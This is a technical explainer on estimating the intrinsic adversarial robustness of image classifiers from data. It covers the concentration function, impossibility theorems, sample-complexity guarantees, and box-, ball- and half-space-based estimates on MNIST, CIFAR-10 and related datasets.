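# Estimating from data how robust an image classifier could be: concentration and intrinsic robustness

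## What is intrinsic robustness, and why would the shape of the data limit it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "frog" or "ship", to a picture. In 2013 researchers showed that they could make accurate classifiers err by making small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a classifier that withstands it is adversarially robust. Researchers proposed many defences, but new attacks soon broke most of them (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*). Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, has held up better, but the resulting networks still make many more errors on attacked images than on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained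 network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 mislabels 12.70% of unaltered test images and 52.96% of attacked ones, according to *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019).

Better training methods might close most of that gap, or the images may be distributed so that every classifier with some ordinary error must also be fragile. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers can study intrinsic robustness, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a stated class could have on a given distribution of images. It depends on the distribution, the perturbations the adversary may use and an assumed minimum error rate. As Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, it does not depend on the choice of model, so researchers can try to estimate it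 from the images without training a classifier.

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the adversary may make to an image, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget may change every number at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the adversary can make larger changes to a few numbers or smaller changes to many.

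The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness. An ℓ∞ budget has no direct ℓ2 equivalent, so Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball. This turns 0.3 on MNIST into 4.74 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 into 0.98.

### Two ways to count an error

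Let μ be the probability distribution the images come from, and let c be the function that gives every possible input its true label. The error region E of a classifier f is the set of inputs on which f and c differ. The risk of f is μ(E), the probability that an image drawn from μ falls in E. The ε-expansion of E, written E(ε), is E together with every point within distance ε of it.

An adversary with budget ε succeeds on an image x if some point within ε of x lies in the error region, which means that x lies in E(ε). The adversarial risk is the probability that the adversary succeeds on a random image, so it equals μ(E(ε)), and robust accuracy is one minus this.

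Most benchmarks define failure slightly differently. They take a test image labelled "3", perturb it to x′, and record a failure if the classifier no longer answers "3". They compare f(x′) with the original label c(x), whereas the error region is defined by comparing f(x′) with c(x′), the true label of the perturbed image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare these two definitions with a third common one, which counts any change in the classifier's answer from f(x).

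The benchmark count and the error-region count are equal when no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, because then c(x′) and c(x) are the same. The prediction-change count agrees with them only if the classifier is also right on the unperturbed images. For photographs and perturbations too small to notice, most researchers assume that the true label stays the same. If a perturbation within the budget could turn a genuine 3 into a genuine 8, a classifier that answered "8" for the perturbed image would fail the benchmark but make no error under the error-region definition.

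Diochnos and colleagues analysed a toy problem in which these measures give very different results. Inputs are random strings of bits, and a rule accepts a string if certain listed bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits and a learning algorithm has produced a rule that lists those 10 and 90 more. An adversary must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks robust by the prediction-change measure. But flipping at most 11 bits is always enough to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong. Usually the adversary only has to set the true rule's 10 bits to 1, because the learned rule will still reject the string.

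Work on intrinsic robustness uses the error-region definition because it turns a question about classifiers into one about sets and distances. But the definition requires every input to have exactly one true label, including perturbed images that no camera would produce. Prescott and colleagues note that it does not apply where the same input can carry different labels.

### From the error region to the concentration function

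Every classifier has an error region, and its adversarial risk depends on nothing else about it. So the search for the most robust classifier becomes a search for the set that grows least when enlarged. The concentration function records the answer:

h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(E(ε)) : μ(E) ≥ α }

This function gives the smallest probability that a set can have after being enlarged by ε, if its original probability was at least α ("inf", for infimum, covers the case where the probabilities get ever closer to a minimum without reaching it). A distribution is concentrated when this value is large even for small α and ε. Mathematicians had studied the function long before adversarial examples, usually with α fixed at one half.

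The link with robustness takes a few lines. Let f be any classifier and E its error region. Its adversarial risk is μ(E(ε)). Since E is itself a set of probability μ(E), it is among the candidates in the definition of h when α equals the risk of f, and no candidate can fall below the infimum. Therefore

adversarial risk of f ≥ h(μ, risk of f, ε).

Conversely, every set E with probability at least α is the error region of some classifier with risk at least α, namely one that answers correctly outside E and wrongly inside it. So h takes its minimum over exactly the error regions of classifiers with risk at least α, and the lowest adversarial risk among these classifiers is h(μ, α, ε). Their intrinsic robustness is 1 − h(μ, α, ε), which is how Prescott and colleagues state the result.

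The classifier in the second half of that argument is theoretical. Building it would require knowing the true label of every input and then deliberately mislabeling some of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues state that a learning algorithm might reach such a classifier only with great difficulty, or never.

The limit applies only to classifiers with at least some minimum risk α, because a perfect classifier has no error region to enlarge and so has zero adversarial risk on any distribution. The value of α has to be chosen before the limit is calculated. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose 0.01 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 to reflect the best accuracy of classifiers at the time. When they compared the limit with a particular trained network, they raised α to match that network's error rate.

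A set always lies inside its own expansion, so h is at least α and intrinsic robustness is at most 1 − α. With α = 0.05, no estimate can exceed 95%, even for data that are not concentrated at all. The limit applies only to classifiers with risk at least α, so a limit calculated for today's error rates may not hold for a more accurate classifier later on.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes bounds that hold for every classifier from those that assume the classifier already makes some test errors. The bounds that hold for every classifier measure error against the original image's label, and they become relevant once an estimate uses labelled images.

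### A worked example

For one distribution the concentration function has a simple formula. Suppose each "image" is a list of n independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the sets that grow least are half spaces, that is, all points on one side of a flat boundary, and

h = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

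Suppose α = 0.05 and ε = 1. The half space of points whose first coordinate is below −1.645 has probability 0.05. Enlarging it by ε moves the boundary to −0.645 and raises the probability to Φ(−0.645), or about 0.26. Every classifier that errs on at least 5% of inputs therefore has an adversarial risk of at least about 26%, so intrinsic robustness is about 74%. The minimum adversarial risk would be about 9% if α were 0.01, and about 91% if α stayed at 0.05 and ε rose to 3.

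The dimension n does not appear in the formula, but it determines whether a perturbation budget is small relative to the input. A typical point in this distribution has length close to √n, which is about 55 when n is the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. Perturbations of length 3, about 5% of the input's length, are then enough to make every such classifier err on nine inputs out of ten.

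### The impossibility theorems

Calculations of this kind led to theorems in 2018 and 2019 stating that adversarial examples are unavoidable for concentrated distributions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell two concentric spheres apart in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet from a random point on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the nearest error an attack could find was on average only 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. They proved that for any classifier with a fixed error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n in n dimensions, so on this problem the only way to gain much robustness is to make fewer ordinary errors.

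Diochnos and colleagues proved a counterpart for random strings of n bits. An adversary can raise any classifier's risk from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, which is about 117 bits out of 10,000. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, modelled images as the output of a smooth generative model with Gaussian inputs, and counted changes in the classifier's prediction.

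The general statement comes from *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). Suppose that enlarging any set with at least half the probability by a small distance b covers all but a small probability δ, and that the error region E has probability greater than δ. Let E(b) be E enlarged by b. If E(b) had at most half the probability, the points outside it would have at least half, so enlarging that outside set by b would cover enough to overlap E. This is impossible, because every point outside E(b) is more than b away from E. So E(b) has more than half the probability, and enlarging it by b again covers all but δ.

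These results do not settle the question for photographs. Diochnos and colleagues said that their proven bounds did not cover distributions that generate images, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether images are concentrated to later work. Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem for images in the unit cube that applies to any class densities, but its bound weakens as the peak density of a class rises. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so the images occupy a small part of the cube and the peak density is very high.

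They also showed that more pixels do not by themselves lower the limit on robustness. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical copies multiplies the dimension by b² but leaves the limit unchanged, provided the ℓ2 budget grows by a factor of b to match the longer vectors. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and the metric.

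Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence that MNIST differs from the spheres. They identified a half space that contains about 1% of the images and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% had its nearest errors at an average distance of 1.3. So an error region of ordinary size can lie far from most MNIST images, and something else must explain why the network's errors are so close. Theoretical work has continued nonetheless, for instance in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

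### Which way an estimate errs

That half space is an example of the most common kind of estimate, in which a researcher looks for a set of probability at least α that grows little and measures its expansion. Since h is the minimum over all such sets, this expansion is an upper bound on h, and one minus it is a lower bound on intrinsic robustness.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the researcher missed the half space and tried the set of points whose first coordinate is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This set also has probability 0.05, but it expands on two sides, so enlarging it by 1 raises its probability to 0.34. The researcher would correctly report that a robust accuracy of 66% is not ruled out, but the real limit is 74%. A better search moves the reported figure up towards the limit, and cannot move it past the limit if the researcher knows the probabilities exactly.

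If a set-based estimate for a dataset is, say, 80%, concentration does not prevent a classifier with risk α from reaching 80% robust accuracy. The estimate is a lower bound on the limit, so a classifier that exceeded 80% would not contradict the estimate. The bound is only as reliable as the measurement of the set's probability, which in practice comes from a finite sample of images.

An upper bound on robustness requires a statement about all sets at once, so we need to know something about the distribution as a whole. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a generative model produces the images and that its output changes only slowly with its Gaussian input. The isoperimetric inequality then carries over to the images and gives a lower bound on how much every set grows. This yields an upper bound on robustness for the images the model generates, though Prescott and colleagues caution that these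 may differ from the real images the model is meant to imitate.

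## How can concentration be estimated from a finite sample, and when does the estimate converge?

The concentration function h(μ, α, ε) can't be computed directly from a dataset, for two reasons. First, the distribution μ is unknown. CIFAR-10 provides 60,000 images drawn from it, but no formula for the probability of a region. Second, the infimum in the definition ranges over every measurable set in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which no computer can search. Mahloujifar and colleagues proposed a way around both problems, and the half-space estimator of Prescott and colleagues uses the same framework.

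### Why the obvious estimate fails

Given a sample of m images, the usual estimate of an unknown probability μ(E) is μ̂(E), the fraction of the sample that lies in E. The obvious way to estimate concentration is to replace μ with μ̂ and find, among all sets that contain at least a fraction α of the sample, the one whose ε-expansion contains the smallest fraction.

This estimate is uninformative if the sample images lie more than ε apart. If E consists of any αm of the images, every other sample image is more than ε from E, so E(ε) contains no additional sample images and μ̂(E(ε)) is α. No qualifying set can have a smaller expansion, so the estimate is exactly α, whatever the distribution.

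In the Gaussian example, two independent draws from the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions lie about 78 apart, give or take 1. With α = 0.05, the obvious estimate is therefore 0.05 at both ε = 1 and ε = 3, while the true values are 0.26 and 0.91. Collecting more data does not help in practice, because the probability that a second draw lands within distance 1 of a given point is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.

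The error is also dangerous because it overstates how robust a classifier could be. An estimate of 0.05 suggests that a classifier with 5% risk could reach 95% robust accuracy at ε = 3, when the limit is about 9%. The set of isolated points contains 5% of the sample only because we picked it after seeing the sample. Its true probability is zero, so a fresh sample would almost surely contain none of its points.

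### Searching a restricted set family

Mahloujifar and colleagues allow only sets from a chosen family G, simple enough that no member can fit itself around individual images. The concentration function for the family is

h(μ, α, ε; G) = inf { μ(E(ε)) : E in G and μ(E) ≥ α },

and the estimate is h(μ̂, α, ε; G), the same quantity with frequencies in place of probabilities.

For this to work, the frequencies must be close to the probabilities for all sets in G at the same time, because the search may end at any of them. A complexity penalty measures how likely this is to fail. It is a function φ(m, δ) such that, for every distribution μ and a sample of m independent images,

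Pr[ some E in G has |μ(E) − μ̂(E)| ≥ δ ] ≤ φ(m, δ).

φ bounds a probability of failure. Mahloujifar and colleagues took the idea from Scott and Nowak's *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (2006), which studied how to find the smallest region that holds a given share of a distribution.

A common way to obtain a penalty is to use the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number k for which the sets in the family can pick out all 2ᵏ subsets of some k points. Half planes can do this for some three points in a plane but not for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. In n dimensions, half spaces have VC dimension n + 1.

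A family with VC dimension V can divide a sample of m points in only about mⱽ ways. For any one division, the probability of an error of size δ shrinks exponentially as m grows. Since mⱽ grows more slowly than an exponential, the probability that at least one division has such an error goes to zero. The argument fails for the family of all sets because it can divide the sample in 2ᵐ ways.

With penalties φ for the family and φ_ε for the collection of its ε-expansions, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved the following. With probability at least 1 − 2(φ(m, δ) + φ_ε(m, δ)),

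h(μ, α − δ, ε; G) − δ ≤ h(μ̂, α, ε; G) ≤ h(μ, α + δ, ε; G) + δ.

The tolerance δ appears twice on each side because the sample is used to estimate two probabilities, that of the set and that of its expansion.

The proof is short. Suppose that every set in the family, and every expansion, has a frequency within δ of its probability.

- **Lower side.** Let Ê be the set with the smallest expansion on the sample. It contains at least a fraction α of the sample, so its true probability is more than α − δ. By the definition of the concentration function, its expansion then has a true probability of at least h(μ, α − δ, ε; G), and the frequency of that expansion is at most δ lower.
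- **Upper side.** Let E be the set that truly grows least among those with probability at least α + δ. It contains at least a fraction α of the sample, so the search considers it. The frequency of its expansion is at most h(μ, α + δ, ε; G) + δ, and the minimum over the sample cannot be larger.

If no set attains a minimum, a set that comes arbitrarily close to it serves equally well.

Errors in the threshold can matter more than errors in the expansion. In the Gaussian example, with α = 0.05, ε = 1 and a family that includes the half spaces, the true value is 0.26. With δ = 0.01, the theorem places the estimate between about 0.22 and 0.30. Most of this width comes from the threshold, since h is 0.23 at α = 0.04 and 0.29 at α = 0.06. For MNIST, with α = 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 makes the lower bound trivial, because the threshold α − δ is zero.

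### Why a simple family is not enough

Scott and Nowak needed only one penalty because they could calculate the volume of any candidate region and used the sample only to estimate the probability inside it. In the concentration problem, the quantity to minimize is the probability of E(ε), which is also unknown. The expansions therefore need their own penalty, and a simple family can have very complicated expansions.

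Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed an extreme case, a family of sets with VC dimension at most 1 whose ε-expansions have VC dimension at least k, for any k. The construction starts with k points, the centres, placed so far apart that their ε-balls do not overlap. Each of the 2ᵏ subcollections of centres gets its own set, made by placing one new point within ε of each centre in the subcollection and never reusing a point. No two of these sets share a point, so the family cannot pick out every subcollection of even two points. But the ε-expansion of each set contains exactly the centres for which it was built, so the expansions can pick out every subcollection of the k centres.

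A variation on this construction makes a concentration estimate fail. Suppose the distribution puts probability 0.06 on one isolated point p and divides the remaining 0.94 evenly among N centres, where N is at least twice the sample size. The family consists of one set for each choice of at least half the centres, and that set contains p and one new point near each chosen centre. Each set has probability 0.06, and its expansion has probability at least 0.06 + 0.47 = 0.53.

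A sample of N/2 images or fewer misses at least half the centres, so the family has a set whose new points all lie near missed centres. The expansion of this set contains no sampled images other than p. The estimate for α = 0.05 is therefore about 0.06 instead of 0.53, even though the frequencies of the sets themselves are accurate.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that the perturbations in this example can be balls in some metric, even when each input is a single number. It also shows that the difficulty of learning depends on the family and the perturbations together. A learner that must choose a classifier from the family succeeds if the regions near the classifiers' decision boundaries also form a family of finite VC dimension.

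Later theory on robust learning avoids the difficulty in a way that does not work for estimating concentration. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner can compete with the most robust classifier in any family of finite VC dimension, provided it may output a classifier from outside the family. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) shows that, up to constant factors, this takes no more samples in the worst case than ordinary learning with the same kind of guarantee. These theorems concern how well the learner's final classifier performs, whereas a concentration estimate requires the sample frequency of a set's expansion to match its probability, whichever set the search selects.

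Mahloujifar and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments with sets defined by a neural network. Penalties exist for networks of a given size, but nobody had one for the expansions of the sets those networks define. The results on the training images did not carry over to new images, and the generalization gap was large. The researchers excluded decision trees from their theory because they lacked a penalty for the expansions there too.

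When a network defines the set, checking whether an image lies in the expansion means finding out whether any perturbation within the budget moves the image into the set. This is the same problem as attacking the network. An attack that misses some of these perturbations makes the expansion look smaller than it is, so the estimate may no longer be an upper bound on h.

### When the estimate converges

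With a fixed family G, we estimate h(μ, α, ε; G), which may stay above h(μ, α, ε) however many images we collect. Scott and Nowak point out, for their own problem, that a small family cannot approximate the best set for most distributions, while a family rich enough to approximate any set has infinite VC dimension. They therefore enlarge the family as the sample grows.

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to concentration. Let G(1), G(2), … be a sequence of families, with T indexing their complexity. For each T choose a sample size m(T) and a tolerance δ(T). Their theorem states that the estimate h(μ̂, α, ε; G(T)) converges to h(μ, α, ε) with probability 1 if h is continuous in α near the chosen value and four conditions hold:

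1. **The penalties for the families, φ(m(T), δ(T)), have a finite sum over all T.** The sample must grow fast enough, compared with the family, for the probability of a misleading frequency to drop quickly to zero.
2. **The penalties for the expansions also have a finite sum.** This excludes neural networks and decision trees, for which no suitable penalty is known.
3. **The tolerance δ(T) goes to zero.** Otherwise the estimate could stay a fixed distance from the truth. A smaller tolerance makes the penalties larger, so the sample has to grow faster to compensate.
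4. **The restricted value h(μ, α, ε; G(T)) converges to h(μ, α, ε).** The families must eventually contain sets that grow almost as little as the best set of any shape.

In the proof, step T counts as a failure if the estimate falls outside the bounds given by the theorem for a single family. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many failures occur, with probability 1. After the last failure, the estimate stays between two bounds that both converge to h(μ, α, ε). The proof uses the approximation condition both at α and at thresholds slightly above it.

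The estimate can fail to converge if h is not continuous in α. Suppose a distribution has two tight clusters, far apart, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, and all points within a cluster lie within ε of one another. At α = 0.05, the set can be the small cluster, which does not grow when expanded, so h = 0.05. For any α slightly above 0.05, the set must include part of the large cluster, and expanding that part covers the whole cluster, so h = 0.95. The estimate at α = 0.05 is therefore about 0.95 if 4.99% of the sample falls in the small cluster, but about 0.05 if 5.01% does. Larger samples do not stop the estimate from jumping between these values.

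### Rectangles for ℓ∞ and balls for ℓ2

The condition on expansions is easy to meet if expanding a set in the family gives another set in the family. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose one such family for each norm.

For ℓ∞, the candidate sets are the regions outside a union of T axis-aligned boxes. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so expanding such a region by ε moves each face of each box inwards by ε, which gives the region outside T smaller boxes. If boxes touch or overlap, this calculation can overstate the expansion, which can only lower the estimated robustness.

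For ℓ2 they use unions of T balls. Expanding a union of balls by ε increases every radius by ε.

In both cases one penalty covers the sets and their expansions. The VC dimension of either family grows in proportion to at most nT log T, where n is the number of coordinates, and the proof uses the penalty

φ(m, δ) = 8 exp(nT log T log m − mδ²/128).

With δ = 1/T and at least T⁴ images, the negative term eventually dominates as T grows, and the penalties have a finite sum. Small boxes or small balls can approximate any region, so the approximation condition also holds. Under a regularity assumption on the distribution, both estimates therefore converge to the true concentration function wherever it is continuous in α. A more careful choice of δ would lower the required number of images from T⁴ to T², but Mahloujifar and colleagues note that convergence would be slower.

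The framework also allows additional constraints on the sets. For example, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, search only for sets of images whose labels people tend to disagree on, and study how the estimator behaves as the sample grows.

### Three sources of error

At any finite sample size, the researcher has a family G, a sample, and the set Ê returned by a search algorithm. Prescott and colleagues split the difference between the truth and the reported figure into three parts:

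h(μ, α, ε) − μ̂(Ê(ε)) =
[h(μ, α, ε) − h(μ, α, ε; G)] (modelling error)
+ [h(μ, α, ε; G) − h(μ̂, α, ε; G)] (sampling error)
+ [h(μ̂, α, ε; G) − μ̂(Ê(ε))] (optimization error).

| Error | Cause | Effect on the estimated risk | What controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The family leaves out the best set | Too high | For boxes and balls, it vanishes as T grows, at an unknown rate |
| Sampling | Frequencies differ from probabilities | Too high or too low | The penalties for the family and its expansions |
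| Optimization | The search misses the best set in the family | Too high | No theorem |

Only the sampling error can push the estimate below the true limit. The obvious estimate at the start of this section has only sampling error, because the family of all sets has no modelling error and the best set on the sample is trivial to find.

Modelling error remains even with unlimited data. If the family contained only two-sided sets like the one in the earlier Gaussian example, the estimate would converge to 0.34 instead of 0.26. For boxes the error goes to zero as T grows, but the proof approximates a region with a grid of small cells, which becomes impractically large in high dimensions. A grid with two cells along each of 3,072 axes has 2³⁰⁷² cells. Images may need far fewer boxes because they occupy a small part of the space, but the theorem does not establish how many.

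The convergence theorem also does not account for optimization error, because it concerns h(μ̂, α, ε; G(T)), the smallest expansion among all sets in the family that qualify on the sample. Finding this minimum for 40 boxes in 3,072 dimensions is a hard combinatorial problem, so Mahloujifar and colleagues use a heuristic search based on clustering. Prescott and colleagues point out that this search is not guaranteed to find the minimum. Their own algorithm has no such guarantee on an arbitrary dataset either. The reported figures could therefore stay above the true limit even if T and the sample both grew without bound.

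A richer family of sets reduces modelling error but increases sampling error and usually makes the search harder. Prescott and colleagues conclude that no single family is likely to be best on all three counts. They recommend families in which the distance from a point to a set has a formula, because researchers can then compute exactly which sample images lie in a set's expansion. This is one of their reasons for preferring half spaces.

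### The theorems at real sample sizes

Mahloujifar and colleagues used T = 40 boxes for the CIFAR-10 estimate at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The rule of T⁴ images would require 2.56 million, about 43 times the 60,000 in CIFAR-10. The full dataset satisfies the rule only up to T = 15.

Satisfying the rule would not have helped much. It describes how fast the sample must grow in the limit, so no single pair of T and m can meet or violate it. For example, the alternative rate of T² requires only 1,600 images at T = 40.

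The theorem for a single family applies at a fixed sample size, so we can calculate its penalty. With n = 3,072, T = 40, m = 2.56 million and δ = 1/40, the positive term in the exponent is about 6.7 million and the negative term is 12.5. The bound on the probability of failure is therefore far above 1 and uninformative. Under the T⁴ rule, the bound drops below 1 only when T exceeds about 600 million.

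Prescott and colleagues prove that for half spaces, a sample of order n log n/δ² is enough for a tolerance of δ, which is fewer images than the order nT log n log T/δ² needed for boxes or balls. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and δ = 0.01, n log n/δ² is about 247 million, using natural logarithms. The theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. The explicit inequality in their proof gives a usable guarantee only from about 23 billion images. With their 30,000 training images, it bounds the error by 5.8, which is uninformative because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1.

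For MNIST, n log n/δ² is about 52 million at δ = 0.01. But α is also 0.01 for MNIST, so a useful tolerance δ would be closer to 0.001, which raises the figure to 5.2 billion.

These requirements are pessimistic because a complexity penalty has to hold for every possible distribution and every set in the family. Prescott and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where they could calculate the true answer. It came within 0.01 of the truth with about 1,000 samples. This is encouraging, but half spaces are the optimal sets for that distribution. We cannot check an estimate this way for image data because the true answer is unknown.

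### What a held-out test set guarantees

The worst-case bounds are large because they cover every set the search might have returned. If the researcher instead measures only the one set the search returned, using images that weren't used to find it, the calculation doesn't involve a VC dimension or the number of coordinates and boxes.

Scott and Nowak give a penalty for finite families that covers this case. For K sets chosen in advance and m fresh images, all K frequencies are within

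√( (ln K + ln(2/η)) / (2m) )

of their probabilities, with probability at least 1 − η. A concentration estimate needs two sets, E and its expansion, so K = 2. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and η = 0.05, the margin is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. With 30,000 test images it is about 0.9 points.

Suppose E contains 6% of 10,000 test images and its expansion contains 18%. With 95% confidence, the true probability of E is at least 4.5% and that of its expansion is at most 19.5%. Then h(μ, 0.045, ε) ≤ 0.195, so intrinsic robustness for classifiers with at least 4.5% risk is at least 80.5%. The formula's 1.5-point margins are cautious for small frequencies like these, where the standard errors are only about 0.24 points for E and 0.38 points for its expansion.

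The threshold in this statement is 4.5%, even though the search may have aimed for 5%. To make a claim about α = 0.05, the researcher has to find a set whose test frequency exceeds 5% by at least the margin. One version of Scott and Nowak's estimator similarly requires the sample frequency to exceed the target by the tolerance, so that the true probability is very likely to reach the target.

The guarantee covers only the measured set. Some other set might grow much less, and no number of test images can rule this out. A held-out test therefore removes the sampling error, up to the margin, from a claim that a robust error region exists, but it does not reduce the modelling or optimization errors.

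Training frequencies do not have this guarantee and can differ considerably from test frequencies. In the 40-box experiment on CIFAR-10, the expansion contained 13.69% of the training images and 18.13% of the test images. Using the training figure would have lowered the estimated unavoidable risk by more than four percentage points.

Mahloujifar and colleagues ran the search on the training images for several values of T and kept the value with the smallest expansion on the test images. The reported frequency is the lowest of several noisy measurements on those test images, so it is likely somewhat too low.

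If the researcher compares J candidate sets on the test images, K in the formula becomes 2J. With 10,000 images, the margin rises from 1.5 points for one candidate to 1.8 for ten and 2.1 for a hundred. These increases are small compared with the gaps between the estimates and the error rates of trained networks. The correction is valid only for candidates built from the training images alone. Reserving a third set of images for choosing T would make it unnecessary.

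The ± figures that Mahloujifar and colleagues attach to their ℓ∞ results are standard deviations over ten runs of the clustering search from random starting points. They reflect how much the search varies, not how well the test images represent the distribution. Prescott and colleagues repeated their experiments on different random splits of the data into training and test halves, so their standard deviations include some of the variation due to sampling.

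All these guarantees assume that the training and test images are independent draws from one distribution. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, may violate this assumption. In the box experiments with α = 0.05, the selected sets contained just over 5% of the training images but almost 9% of the test images. Overfitting might explain the gap, but when Prescott and colleagues pooled the images and split them at random, they found a test frequency of 5.23% with half spaces. If the official training and test parts do differ in content, a test frequency describes only the distribution behind the test part, and the theorems for a single distribution do not apply to the two parts combined.

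## What did the first estimates, built from rectangles and balls, find?

Gilmer and colleagues made the earliest estimate for real images, to find out whether their theorem about spheres had a counterpart for MNIST. They looked for a set that contains about 1% of the distribution and lies far from most images. They chose a half space, since a collection of isolated test images would not work and the best sets on a sphere are the caps that half spaces cut off.

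A sphere is the same in every direction, but MNIST images vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction of greatest variation, called the top principal component, and moved a flat boundary along it until 1% of the training images lay beyond the boundary. On the test images, the resulting half space had the probability of 1% and the average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 mentioned earlier.

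A half space's distance from the images depends heavily on its direction. A half space along a direction of low variation had a probability of only 0.0001, yet its average distance from the images was 0.084. An error region can therefore be a hundred times less probable than another and still lie almost eighty times closer to the images.

Because of the distant half space, no theorem can show that every set of probability 0.01 lies, on average, closer than 6.59 to an MNIST image. Gilmer and colleagues suggested looking for a stronger bound that applies only to error regions a trained model could have.

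An average distance does not determine how many images an adversary can reach with perturbations of limited size. When Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the half-space method to MNIST for comparison, the average distance to the half space was 6.59, but 23.40% of test images lay within 4.74 of it. Their own searches directly minimize the percentage of images within reach.

### Wrapping dense clusters in boxes

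For ℓ∞ perturbations, Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for error regions outside a union of T boxes, which are rectangles in many dimensions. They reasoned that images of different classes probably gather in separate dense clusters. If an error region contains even a few images from a dense cluster, its expansion soon covers the whole cluster. The search therefore wraps the dense clusters in boxes and puts the errors outside, in these steps:

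1. For each training image, compute the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences over all pixel values) to its 50th nearest neighbour. Sort the images by this distance, so that those in the densest areas come first.
2. Take the densest fraction q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each image to its nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres.
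3. Around each centre, draw the smallest box that contains every image in the cluster.
4. Enlarge every box by ε on all sides. The error region is everything outside the enlarged boxes.
5. If the error region contains at least a fraction α of the training images, record the adversarial risk and try a larger q. If not, try a smaller q. Repeat until the range of possible values for q is no wider than 0.005, which takes eight rounds, and keep the q with the lowest adversarial risk.

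The adversarial risk in step 5 is the fraction of images outside the original boxes, because every point inside an original box is at least ε away from the error region. An image outside all the original boxes but inside an enlarged one is classified correctly, but an adversary can move it into the error region.

A box sets a permitted range for each pixel value, and an image is outside the box if even one value is out of range. The error region therefore contains unusual images. On MNIST, for example, it could include a digit with ink in a corner where the images in the dense clusters have none.

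The boxes also contain many images that weren't in the clusters. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the algorithm clustered the densest 73.4% of the training images, but the boxes contained 86.3% of the full training set. For MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 62.9% and 92.7%.

The search over q relies on an observation rather than a proof. In a CIFAR-10 run with 30 boxes, both the risk and the adversarial risk fell as q increased, so the best choice was the largest q that still left enough images in the error region. On a 32-processor server, the CIFAR-10 search with 40 boxes took 76 minutes to find the nearest neighbours and about two more hours to finish.

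### Results for ℓ∞

Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the risk and adversarial risk of the regions they found, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | ε | Boxes (T) | Risk, test images | Adversarial risk, training images | Adversarial risk, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
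| MNIST (α = 0.01) | 0.1 | 5 | 1.23% | 3.65% | 3.64% |
| | 0.2 | 10 | 1.11% | 5.76% | 5.89% |
| | 0.3 | 10 | 1.15% | 7.34% | 7.24% |
| | 0.4 | 10 | 1.21% | 9.89% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 (α = 0.05) | 2/255 | 10 | 5.72% | 7.29% | 8.13% |
| | 4/255 | 20 | 6.05% | 11.43% | 13.66% |
| | 8/255 | 40 | 5.94% | 13.69% | 18.13% |
| | 16/255 | 75 | 5.28% | 19.77% | 28.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST (α = 0.05) | 0.1 | 10 | 5.92% | 10.30% | 11.56% |
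| | 0.2 | 10 | 6.00% | 13.44% | 14.82% |
| | 0.3 | 10 | 6.13% | 17.46% | 18.87% |
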